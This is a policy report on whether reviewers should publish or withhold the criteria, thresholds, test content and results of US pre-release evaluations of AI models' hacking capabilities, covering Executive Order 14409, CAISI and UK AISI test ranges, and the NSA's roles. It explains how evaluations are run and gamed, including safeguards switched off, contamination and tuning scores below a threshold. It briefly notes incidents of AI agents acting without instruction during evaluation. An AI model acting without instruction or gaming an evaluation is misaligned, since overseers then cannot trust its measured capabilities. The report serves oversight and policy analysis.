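# Public Criteria and Secret Tests: Transparency and Confidentiality in Pre-Release Evaluation of AI Cyber Capabilities

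## Cyber testing before release and what can be disclosed about it

Pre-release cyber evaluation measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can break into computer systems before its developer releases it to the public. The models are large language models, which can write and run code as well as prose. Developers test their own models, and governments increasingly test them too. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that a testing centre in the US Commerce Department had already completed more than 40 evaluations when the three companies agreed in May 2026 to share unreleased models with it. The centre is now called CAISSI, but its published reports use CAISI, its name until autumn 2026. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A further US process began with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026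 (the Order), published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the Order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified measurement to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

A developer facing any of these reviews will want to know what the reviewers will judge its model on. The reviewers can disclose a rule, for instance that they restrict any model able to take over a small company's network without human help. They could also disclose the simulated network, its flaws and the scoring program, but then the developer could train its model on the test, and others might learn how to attack a real system. Under the Order, a developer may not get even the rule. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that developers may not know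 beforehand whether their models meet the threshold.

In this report, review criteria are the rules of a review: which models it covers, what reviewers measure, the threshold, the procedure and timetable, and what follows from a result. Test content is the tasks, target systems, exploits, solutions and scoring code used to take the measurements. The threshold is the measured level of capability at which reviewers designate or restrict a model. It is one of the criteria, although it cannot always be separated cleanly from the test.

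### How an evaluation runs

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define precisely, in advance, the capability they want to measure, which also limits what they can claim afterwards. Ten governments and bodies, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, agreed on this guidance. It mainly concerns tests with written answers. In most serious hacking tests, a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. Agentic tests fall outside the guidance's scope, though the network holds that its practices apply to many of them.

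The tasks vary widely in size. A capture-the-flag challenge is a self-contained exercise in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results by difficulty. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Other tasks use flaws in real software. The model may have to find a flaw itself, or evaluators may supply a known one and test how much the model can do with it. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, supplies known flaws. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as having 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with 16 markers of progress towards a working exploit.

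Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from the evaluation company Irregular, argues that such scenarios need their own scoring method because real operations link many tasks and tests of single tasks are starting to become too easy for models.

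Test scores also depend on which safeguards are active. The public version of a model refuses many hacking requests, and a refusal scores the same as an inability to do the task. CAISI therefore tested the capabilities of the American models with their system-level safeguards (the filters around the model) switched off, but left in place any tendency to refuse that came from training. It switched the filters back on for separate tests of how easily an ordinary user could misuse the models. Readers who see only a score cannot tell whether it measures capability or ease of misuse.

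Evaluators also give the model tools and a computing budget, usually in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the institute caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and that this understates what the models can do. On the ranges it allows 100 million, and scores were still rising at that limit. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents a test built on real web applications and simulated company networks, likewise predicts that longer budgets and better tools will raise success rates, and that refusals and technical failures will lower them.

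Because a model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, evaluators repeat each task, and how they combine the results can determine whether a model meets a threshold. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, ten attempts each at The Last Ones, with the same budget; UK AISI / CAISI (2026) later gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 ten. Mythos Preview took over the whole network three times and averaged 22 steps. Kimi K3 took it over once and averaged 17 steps, while Opus 4.6 never took it over and averaged 16. Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 would both meet a threshold of "any complete takeover", but only Mythos Preview would meet "an average of 20 steps". None of the three would meet "a takeover in most attempts", although a newer version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI later received would, having succeeded in six of ten attempts.

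Small differences in set-up also matter near a threshold. CAISI's July report gives the Chinese model GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, while the joint report on Kimi K3 gives it 24 per cent. The gap is modest and may reflect some change in the testing, but with a threshold of 22 per cent, the model would have fallen below it in the first report and above it in the second. A score above the threshold would not establish that a model can defeat a well-run company's defences, because The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path deliberately built through the network.

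### What reviewers can publish or withhold

Officials could publish or withhold each of seven parts of a review: its scope, its procedure and timetable, the capability measured, the threshold, the test content, the results, and the decision with its reasons.

Developers want to know early which models the government will review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should be able to predict this before it finishes training a model. But a public threshold gives developers a reason to design models that stay below it. De Mooy makes this point about thresholds based on computing power, which a developer can avoid by using a little extra computing power to add capability after the main training run.

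The procedure and timetable matter to developers planning a launch and to their customers. The Order gives the government access for up to 30 days before a covered model goes to "trusted partners", the organisations chosen to receive it ahead of general release. De Mooy objects that outsiders do not know when this period starts or what happens when it ends. Publishing the timetable seems to carry little risk, though a fixed deadline would let an uncooperative developer stall.

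Security staff and academics want to know which capability a test measures so they can judge whether it is relevant to them. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* says that classified criteria also make it harder for officials and companies to form shared expectations. The concern about disclosure is that a list of what reviewers measure also shows what they do not. UK AISI has accepted that risk by stating openly that its ranges lack defenders.

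The threshold is the most disputed item. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot find out what it is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. But if it were published, a developer could tune a model to score just below it. A useful public threshold would also need units that make sense without the test, because outsiders can learn very little from a score of 60 per cent on a test they have not seen. One candidate is the time a human would take to do the same tasks. UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, within the 2.5-million-token cap, would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. However, the longest task in that suite takes 12 hours, and the strongest models of spring 2026 had nearly exhausted the suite, so a threshold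 in those units could soon require harder tasks.

A developer disputing its score would want to inspect the test content, as would a researcher who suspects a faulty task. But publishing that content could help attackers. It could also cause contamination, the exposure of a model to test items in training, which makes its score misleading. Publication risks more with a private range, which may contain solutions that exist nowhere else, than with ExploitBench, which is already public.

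Hospitals, banks and other users want test results because they affect how quickly these users need to patch. But publishing a high score may attract people who want to steal the model. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives another reason to withhold results: early knowledge of offensive capabilities could give the US government a strategic advantage that it would rather not share.

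Test results do not dictate the release decision. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly, yet sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) note that the two models were level on a range of cyber tests. They were not level on every test, as CAISI found Mythos Preview well ahead on ExploitBench and slightly behind on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Those were company decisions, but a government's decisions could also diverge from its own test scores. A developer needs to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest a restriction, and customers need to know them in order to plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the further argument that the NSA Director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check to catch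 a mistake. However, giving full reasons might expose test content or a developer's trade secrets.

Different rules apply to an eighth item, any real flaw that a model under test finds in somebody else's software. The people with most at stake are the software's maker and users, who may have no part in the review. Disclosing the flaw early helps attackers exploit it, while staying silent indefinitely leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. The Order provides for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to validate software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. The timing of disclosure should therefore depend on when the patch is ready, regardless of what happens to the model.

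### Four kinds of secrecy

People who defend or attack "secrecy" in these reviews often mean different things by it. When the government classifies information, it formally restricts access to people with clearance, on national security grounds. The Order applies classification to the benchmarking process.

Commercial confidentiality protects the developer. The Order provides for nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms when a company hands over a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows why a company might insist on them. Participation may bring probing questions about architecture and training data, and federal systems holding those details could attract attackers. The developer can waive this protection, at least for its own information.

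Test security protects the measurement and does not require classification. The US standards agency NIST runs AITE, a voluntary programme on image analysis. It gives models "blind" data that developers are not meant to train on (Defense One, 2026), and NIST (2026) has committed to displaying the task, metric, scores and uncertainty for each eligible model. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 model hints at the value of unseen items. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models about two months old, but CAISI's evaluations, which include non-public tests, put it level with one about eight months old. Other differences between the two sets of tests could account for some of that gap. The need for test security ends when evaluators retire the items.

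Lastly, officials may simply not publish a document they hold. This seems to be the case with the voluntary framework, which sets the terms on which developers give the US government early access. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials completed it by their August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The Order describes the benchmarking process as "classified", but not the framework, though officials may have classified parts of it since. If they have not, the need to protect exploits or keep a test unseen does not explain why the timetable has been withheld.

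### One model through the review

Suppose a developer submits a model called Kestrel to reviewers, who examine any model that scores above a certain level on a public screening test. The review takes 30 days. Kestrel gets ten attempts at a private test range and completes four full takeovers, where the threshold is three. During the review, it also finds an unknown flaw in a real file-transfer program. The reviewers ask the developer to release Kestrel only to trusted partners for two months. The table shows what four readers would learn from each item if the reviewers published it.

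| Item | Kestrel's developer | A rival developer | A hospital | An attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether to expect a review | Whether its next model falls inside | Which products get a review at all | Which models escape review |
| Procedure and timetable | When it can plan a launch | When Kestrel may reach the market | When to prepare for it | How long reviewers hold an unreleased model |
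| Capability measured | What to test in-house | The same | Whether the test resembles its own network | Which skills go unmeasured |
| Threshold | How near the line it stands, if it has a comparable test | A level to stay beneath | What "covered" means in practice | Roughly how capable a covered model is |
| Test content | The answers, too late for this review | The answers, in time to train on them | Little it can use | Any exploits that work outside the range |
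| Results | That Kestrel crossed the line by one | How its own model compares | How urgently to strengthen its defences | That Kestrel is worth stealing |
| Decision and reasons | What to contest or change | How reviewers treat a narrow result | Whether and when it can get access | Who holds Kestrel, if the notice names partners |
| Flaw in the file-transfer program | What its model can do to real software | Much the same | What to patch, once a patch exists | A way into unpatched systems |

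Because the margin is narrow, the developer and the hospital have reason to want to know the procedure as well as the result. If Kestrel's true success rate is 40 per cent, and the attempts are independent, it would still escape designation by luck in about one review out of six, with two takeovers or fewer. A hospital that learned only that Kestrel was "not covered" could easily be reassured. It would do better to see the four out of ten, which doesn't require a look inside the range. The flaw in the file-transfer program is more urgent. Its maker needs the details at once, and the hospital needs a patch, perhaps well before the 30 days are up.

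## How the United States tests models under classification

Section 3 of the Order, on model testing, gives three departments 60 days to set up a secret method of measuring models' hacking ability and to design the terms on which developers can hand models over early. The three departments are the Treasury; the Department of War (a secondary name for the Defense Department), acting through the Director of the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. They must consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but Commerce does not share responsibility for the task.

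### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3(a) of the Order, as published in the Federal Register, calls for "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". Benchmarking means giving different models the same tasks so that evaluators can compare their scores. The clause lists no tasks and does not define "advanced". Officials must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Order does not define that term.

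The Order's wording does not clearly require the threshold to be secret. "Classified" describes the benchmarking process. If that process includes determining the threshold, the threshold is presumably classified too. But the sentence can also be read as giving officials two separate tasks, developing a classified process and determining a threshold, and on that reading the Order allows them to publish the threshold. Constantin reports that both the benchmarks and the thresholds are classified. If the second reading is right, officials chose to classify the threshold and could reverse that choice without a new order.

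The clause then gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director (the White House's lead official on cyber policy), the President's science adviser and the Director of CISA, but does not need their agreement. Grammatically, "such a determination" refers to determining the threshold. A later clause states only that "the Federal Government" will determine whether a given model meets it. Ropes & Gray read the Order as also giving the NSA Director the final decision on designation. This is the usual reading and probably the intended one. The firm stresses how unusual it is to give this role to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

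Section 3(a) also allows officials to share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so the Order does not require complete secrecy even about the classified part of the process. The permission covers assessments, meaning how models performed, and does not mention tasks or scoring code. Officials decide whether to share, and the Order creates no enforceable rights under Section 5(c), so a developer who cannot get its own score has no claim to it under this clause. A researcher without a security clearance could receive only what officials had declassified or written up in unclassified form. Still, the clause does not limit "researchers" to people who work for the government or the developer, so officials could use it to brief outside academics.

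Section 3(b) requires officials to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under the framework's first item, a developer can ask the government to determine whether a model still under development meets the designation. This partly answers the complaint that developers can't know beforehand whether the NSA will designate their models. But the Order sets no deadline for the government to respond, and a developer has to bring a model to the government to get an answer. A published threshold would let developers privately estimate whether their models meet the designation.

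The second item covers early access. Under the Order, the government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Public release comes later, and the Order does not specify how much later. Press accounts often get this timing slightly wrong. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes companies sharing previews of models before releasing them to the public, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* puts the access at up to 30 days before the companies release them.

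The difference can amount to months. Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the invented model from the first section, plans to send it to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the Order, government access could begin on 30 January, 91 days before public release. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, access would begin on 1 April, after hospitals and banks among the partners had been using Kestrel for a month. The word "other" also implies that the government is a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model.

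Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the Order. The clause does not oblige it to postpone the partner release if the testers have not finished, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify risks. It is also unclear when the period starts. The clause gives access to "covered frontier models", so somebody must already have decided that the model is covered. Officials can hardly decide that without testing the model or relying on the developer's own figures. Either they decide within the 30 days, which leaves less time for everything else, or they need an earlier period of access that the Order does not provide for.

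The clause provides for terms that protect a developer's secrets and for a requirement on "use", which could limit what agencies do with a model they hold, apart from testing it. Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the terms closely before opting in, because the Order leaves the details to negotiation.

Under the third item, developers and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access. The stated purposes are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but the Order gives no selection criteria. Section 2 separately directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Officials may have such operators in mind as partners, but the Order does not limit the choice to them. A large software company might also qualify.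 Ropes & Gray expects that the choice of partners could create tiers in the market, with some firms getting the most capable models before their competitors.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limits only how officials may read section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. The administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, an episode that the Congressional Research Service contrasts with the Order's voluntary approach. Developers can skip the review without breaking any rule in the Order, but they still face informal pressure to take part. Industry executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards (Ramkumar,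 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*).

### Testing before the Order

The government had been testing unreleased models for almost two years when the President signed the Order. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. These research agreements contained no thresholds or designations. The Congressional Research Service notes that they also did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover all frontier companies.

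In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as largely unchanged despite the new emphasis on speed. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI was to lead "unclassified" evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. That left room for another agency to lead classified evaluations, although no process like the Order's existed yet.

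The two were less separate by the following spring. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "support testing in classified environments". Evaluators from across government could take part, and they gave feedback through an interagency group of experts called the TRAINS Taskforce. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By early May, CAISI, a civilian centre, therefore had agreements with five large developers.

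Evaluators can test a model in a classified environment without classifying the standard. They might work in a secure facility because they are using secret information about a target, and still publish the level they were testing for. The Order went further by classifying the benchmarking process and placing the determination with the NSA. The available accounts do not establish why officials thought this necessary. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, was certainly part of the background, and Gold reports that it helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that CAISI had far fewer technical staff and much less computing power than the companies it was testing. That may be a reason to involve a larger agency, but it has no bearing on whether the threshold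 should be secret.

Trump called off the first planned signing of an executive order because, he said, he did not want the government to slow innovation. He signed the Order on 2 June.

### The framework and the August briefing

The White House met the Order's 1 August deadline for the framework but would not comment on whether it planned to publish the document, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the testing metrics either. Constantin reports that the framework itself is not classified, so classification does not seem to be the reason for withholding the document as a whole.

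Officials explained the framework to companies at a closed White House meeting on 4 August. Staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI took part, according to five people familiar with the meeting who spoke to Reuters (CNA, *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports discontent among developers outside that group. Before the meeting, Semafor had pointed out that companies without a briefing might have to decide whether to join a programme whose terms they hadn't read.

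Accounts differ on how much the large companies knew beforehand. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's sources said that these three and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if officials changed the draft or showed the companies only part of it. The discrepancy matters because the Order told officials to design the framework with developers, and it leaves unclear which developers helped write rules that their smaller rivals could not read.

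The most important rule to emerge from the meeting would exempt open-weight models from the tests. Developers of these models publish the parameters, so anyone can download a copy, change it and run it on their own machines. Two people described the exemption to Reuters, and three described it to POLITICO, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exemption extends to Chinese developers. The agreement between these reports makes the exemption very likely, but it is weaker evidence than the number of outlets suggests, because all the sources were describing the same meeting and some may have spoken to more than one reporter.

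Section 3 does not mention an exemption for open-weight models. Officials added the exemption when they designed the framework, told a handful of companies about it, and left everyone else to learn of it from anonymous sources. Announcing it officially would probably not have helped attackers, since newspapers reported it within a day.

The US government does test open-weight models despite the exemption. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results. CAISI can test a Chinese model after release and publish its findings, while an American company's closed model may go through a classified process before release, and nobody is required to report the outcome.

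Ramkumar gives the fullest account of which models the framework covers. People familiar with it told him that it applies to closed American models whose cybersecurity and hacking capabilities are state of the art on performance benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably need to work with the administration, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The same people warned that developers and the White House could interpret "state of the art" differently.

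The phrase "state of the art" could also make the framework depart from the Order. Section 3(a) calls for a threshold, which suggests a fixed level of capability, but "state of the art" is a comparison with other models, so the level rises whenever a better model appears. If a company finished a closed model in 2027 that was exactly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April 2026, it could do the same damage, at least to networks that had not improved their defences. A fixed threshold that covered Mythos Preview would also cover this model, but a state-of-the-art test might not, because several models might be well ahead of it by then. The classified threshold may resolve this, perhaps by defining the phrase numerically, but a developer outside the August meeting can't tell whether the required level is fixed or relative.

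Officials have said little on the record about any of this. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference in Las Vegas that the framework needed a "flexible" structure that encouraged companies and government to share information. He said a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and "would be obsolete 48 hours after" officials had put it through their process. This is an argument against binding regulation, but a much weaker one for keeping the framework private, because officials can revise a published document as often as they like unless the law requires a formal procedure each time. On the day of the briefing, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on legislation to make testing of the most advanced American models permanent.

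### The NSA as tester and customer

The NSA assesses models under the Order, but it also wants to use them. Three days after the Order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA already had some access. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June that sections of the agency had lost access to a later Anthropic model.

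On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in Maryland that the agency was seeking access to all the models on the market. In *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes the agency as taking a key role in the voluntary programme. According to ExecutiveGov's article *Tim Kosiba*, he said talks were under way with several developers to carry out the White House's directive on voluntary testing. Kosiba did not name the companies or confirm that any of them had given the NSA a model before its public release. He also did not indicate whether the pre-release arrangement was fully running, almost four weeks after the White House had declared the framework complete.

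His request was also much wider than section 3(b), which concerns covered frontier models for up to 30 days. "All the models" would include many that fall far below the threshold. ExecutiveGov links the request to the agency's plans to acquire AI faster, and says access could take the form of a service hosted by the company, a copy in a government-controlled environment, or use of the model to test the security of classified networks. The last of these is operational work for the NSA's own benefit. A company that hands over a model for assessment will therefore want to know which uses the terms allow, so the requirement on "use" in section 3(b) could matter.

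None of this shows that the agency's interest as a customer has influenced its judgement as an assessor, but the combination of roles makes it harder for outsiders to take its determinations on trust. The agency might be lenient towards a supplier it depends on, or it might designate models readily because designation brings early access. There are also good reasons to involve it, since an agency that breaks into and defends networks ought to be better than most at judging whether a model can do so. Ropes & Gray add that foreign developers' own governments may object if they submit a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

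It is also unclear how much of the testing the NSA does itself. The Order assigns the determination to the NSA's Director without specifying who runs the benchmarks, and the Congressional Research Service lists the division of technical work among the details left open. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, which suggests a continuing role for CAISI. The NSA keeps its benchmarks secret, but it has worked with CAISI on published procedures. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction during training or evaluation, covering preparation, containment and notifying the government. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center helped to write them, along with CAISI under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards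 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name followed a late-September order in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* describes.

### Astra and the public record

In early September Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios that the company had submitted its new model, Astra, for review and that the process had been "productive". His statement is the clearest public sign since August that a developer has put a model through review. It does not show whether the NSA designated Astra, how long the government had it or whether officials helped to choose its first users. Altman may not have been referring to the classified benchmarking process. In remarks quoted by CBS News, he spoke of engaging with "the safety institutes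 in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere". The American institute became CAISI, and OpenAI had been sending it models under an agreement made long before the Order.

CBS News also reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether they took part. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Several organisations called for its release that month, including the signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

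The table summarizes the public record. One entry relies on The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*, a minor outlet's report of what a White House official said about the purpose of the tests.

| Part of the review | Officially known or said on the record | Reported from unnamed sources | Unknown to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework document | The White House says it is complete | It may stay private (The Straits Times) | Whether and when officials will publish it |
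| Scope | Participation is voluntary; the Order has no exemption for open-weight models | Closed US models at the state of the art; open-weight models exempt (Ramkumar) | How officials define "state of the art" |
| Procedure and timetable | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Officials briefed large developers on 4 August (CNA) | When the 30 days start, and how long a determination takes |
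| Capability measured | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | Finding vulnerabilities and penetrating outside networks, among others (The Yeshiva World) | The difficulty of the tasks, the computing budget, and whether safeguards are on |
| Threshold | The Director of the NSA determines it | Performance benchmarks decide which models qualify (Ramkumar) | The level and its units |
| Test content | It belongs to a classified process | The framework would mirror existing evaluations (Semafor) | Whether the NSA uses CAISSI's tests or its own |
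| Results | Officials may share assessments "as appropriate"; Altman says OpenAI submitted Astra | Nothing specific | Which models the NSA has assessed or designated |
| Decision and reasons | Section 3 authorises no mandatory licence; developers and government choose partners together | Nothing specific | Who the partners are, and what a developer can do about a mistaken designation |

Much of the last column has little to do with exploits. Officials could announce when the 30 days start, or how long a determination normally takes, without describing any task. The computing budget is more closely related to the test itself, though UK AISI publishes the budgets for its own ranges.

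### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers. Companies will run internal controls during training and deployment, for instance to ensure that models do not hack into systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, third-party auditors will assess them independently, and an independent committee of the board will review the audit reports and enforce any remedies. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

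The NSA's process lacks an outside check, and nothing made public by early December gives independent auditors that role. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from the Order, towards what the President called self-policing. Officials acting under the Order measure what a model can do, while an auditor under the Accord is hired by a company to check whether its controls on its models work. An auditor could still help the NSA, for example by confirming that the model a company released is the one officials tested, but none of the reported commitments requires this. An auditor without clearance also could not inspect the classified benchmarks.

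The signatories also differ from the companies that have testing agreements with CAISI. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, did not. According to Ramkumar, Meta may have no model that the framework covers.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies to set dates. CNA reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim for a board committee to meet by the end of January to review compliance. The White House's statement, as CNA relays it, does not mention the classified benchmarking process or the voluntary framework.

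The task force could still connect the two. Trump announced it on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists cybersecurity, standards and how companies report breaches among the task force's subjects. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027 unless the White House extends its work.

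## Three positions on what should be public

Officials deliberately withheld much of the missing information about the American review, and critics disagree about how much they should release. Officials and a few commentators want to keep both the voluntary framework and the tests confidential. A coalition of advocacy groups wants the government to publish the framework but has not asked it to publish the tests. Several policy analysts want public review criteria, secret test content and a check on the tests by someone outside the process.

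### Confidential framework and tests

Officials have said little about why they prefer confidentiality. The Order, as published in the Federal Register, classifies the benchmarking process without giving a reason. When the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, an official said the administration was not going to "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said the White House did not plan to publish the document. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons, according to *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Officials had told the invited companies that they would hold a public event later that month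 to promote the framework, so they evidently did not mind people knowing it existed. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found it unclear whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comment from outside experts, or something else.

The government gave formal reasons on 30 October, in a letter to Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that had sued for the records. The fullest public summary of the letter is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a little-known news site. The government withheld the entire framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, under three exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. One exemption covers national security, and officials wrote that disclosure could reasonably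 be expected to cause "grave damage". Another rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects some of what companies tell the government about cyber threats. The third covers legal advice, presidential communications and internal deliberation.

Officials also withheld 28 messages, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identified trusted partners to AI companies. They withheld them because, they said, the names came from confidential customer lists. If Bot Mutiny describes the messages correctly, officials were approving partners for early access to a covered model weeks before they had finished the framework.

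The national security exemption applies only to information properly classified under an executive order, but the official who spoke to Axios in August seemed to treat the framework as unclassified. Officials have not publicly explained this apparent discrepancy.

They have been equally quiet about CAISI's reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* story, based on unnamed sources, that officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the Order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House urging it to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department for the "specific justifications", along with other questions about the centre (Khanna, 2026). CAISI published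 its report on GLM-5.2 in July, so the pause either had ended or did not cover Chinese open-weight models.

A defender of confidentiality can make a better case than officials have, from four premises:

1. A published threshold would show foreign governments and criminals what American officials can measure and which capabilities they fear.
2. A government gains from knowing about a hacking capability before others do, and publication would give that lead away.
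3. Companies tell officials more when they are confident that it will go no further.
4. The science of measuring these models is young, and officials should not commit themselves to rules that they will soon have to change.

The conclusion is that officials should show the framework only to companies taking part in reviews, and keep the tests within government.

Officials do not seem to have made the argument about the threshold in public, though their claim of grave damage may rest on it. Suppose the rule covered any model that could take over a network of 20 machines without setting off a standard alarm system. A foreign intelligence service would learn from it that the NSA has a test with working alarms and worries less about models that get caught. The service could also estimate how capable any covered model must be, and look for skills that the rule leaves out.

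Early knowledge of a model's capabilities has public supporters. Jen Roberts, one of the experts whose reactions the Atlantic Council collected, predicted that the Order would give the United States an offensive cyber advantage. Tyler Saltsman, chief executive of EdgeRunner AI, argued in remarks carried by TechTarget that a voluntary process lets the government gather intelligence on emerging capabilities without slowing innovation. If reviewers discovered on the third day that Kestrel could break into a widely used make of router, the government would have up to 27 days to protect its own routers or attack an adversary's before other trusted partners received the model. If reviewers published the result at once, the adversary would have the same 27 days to prepare.

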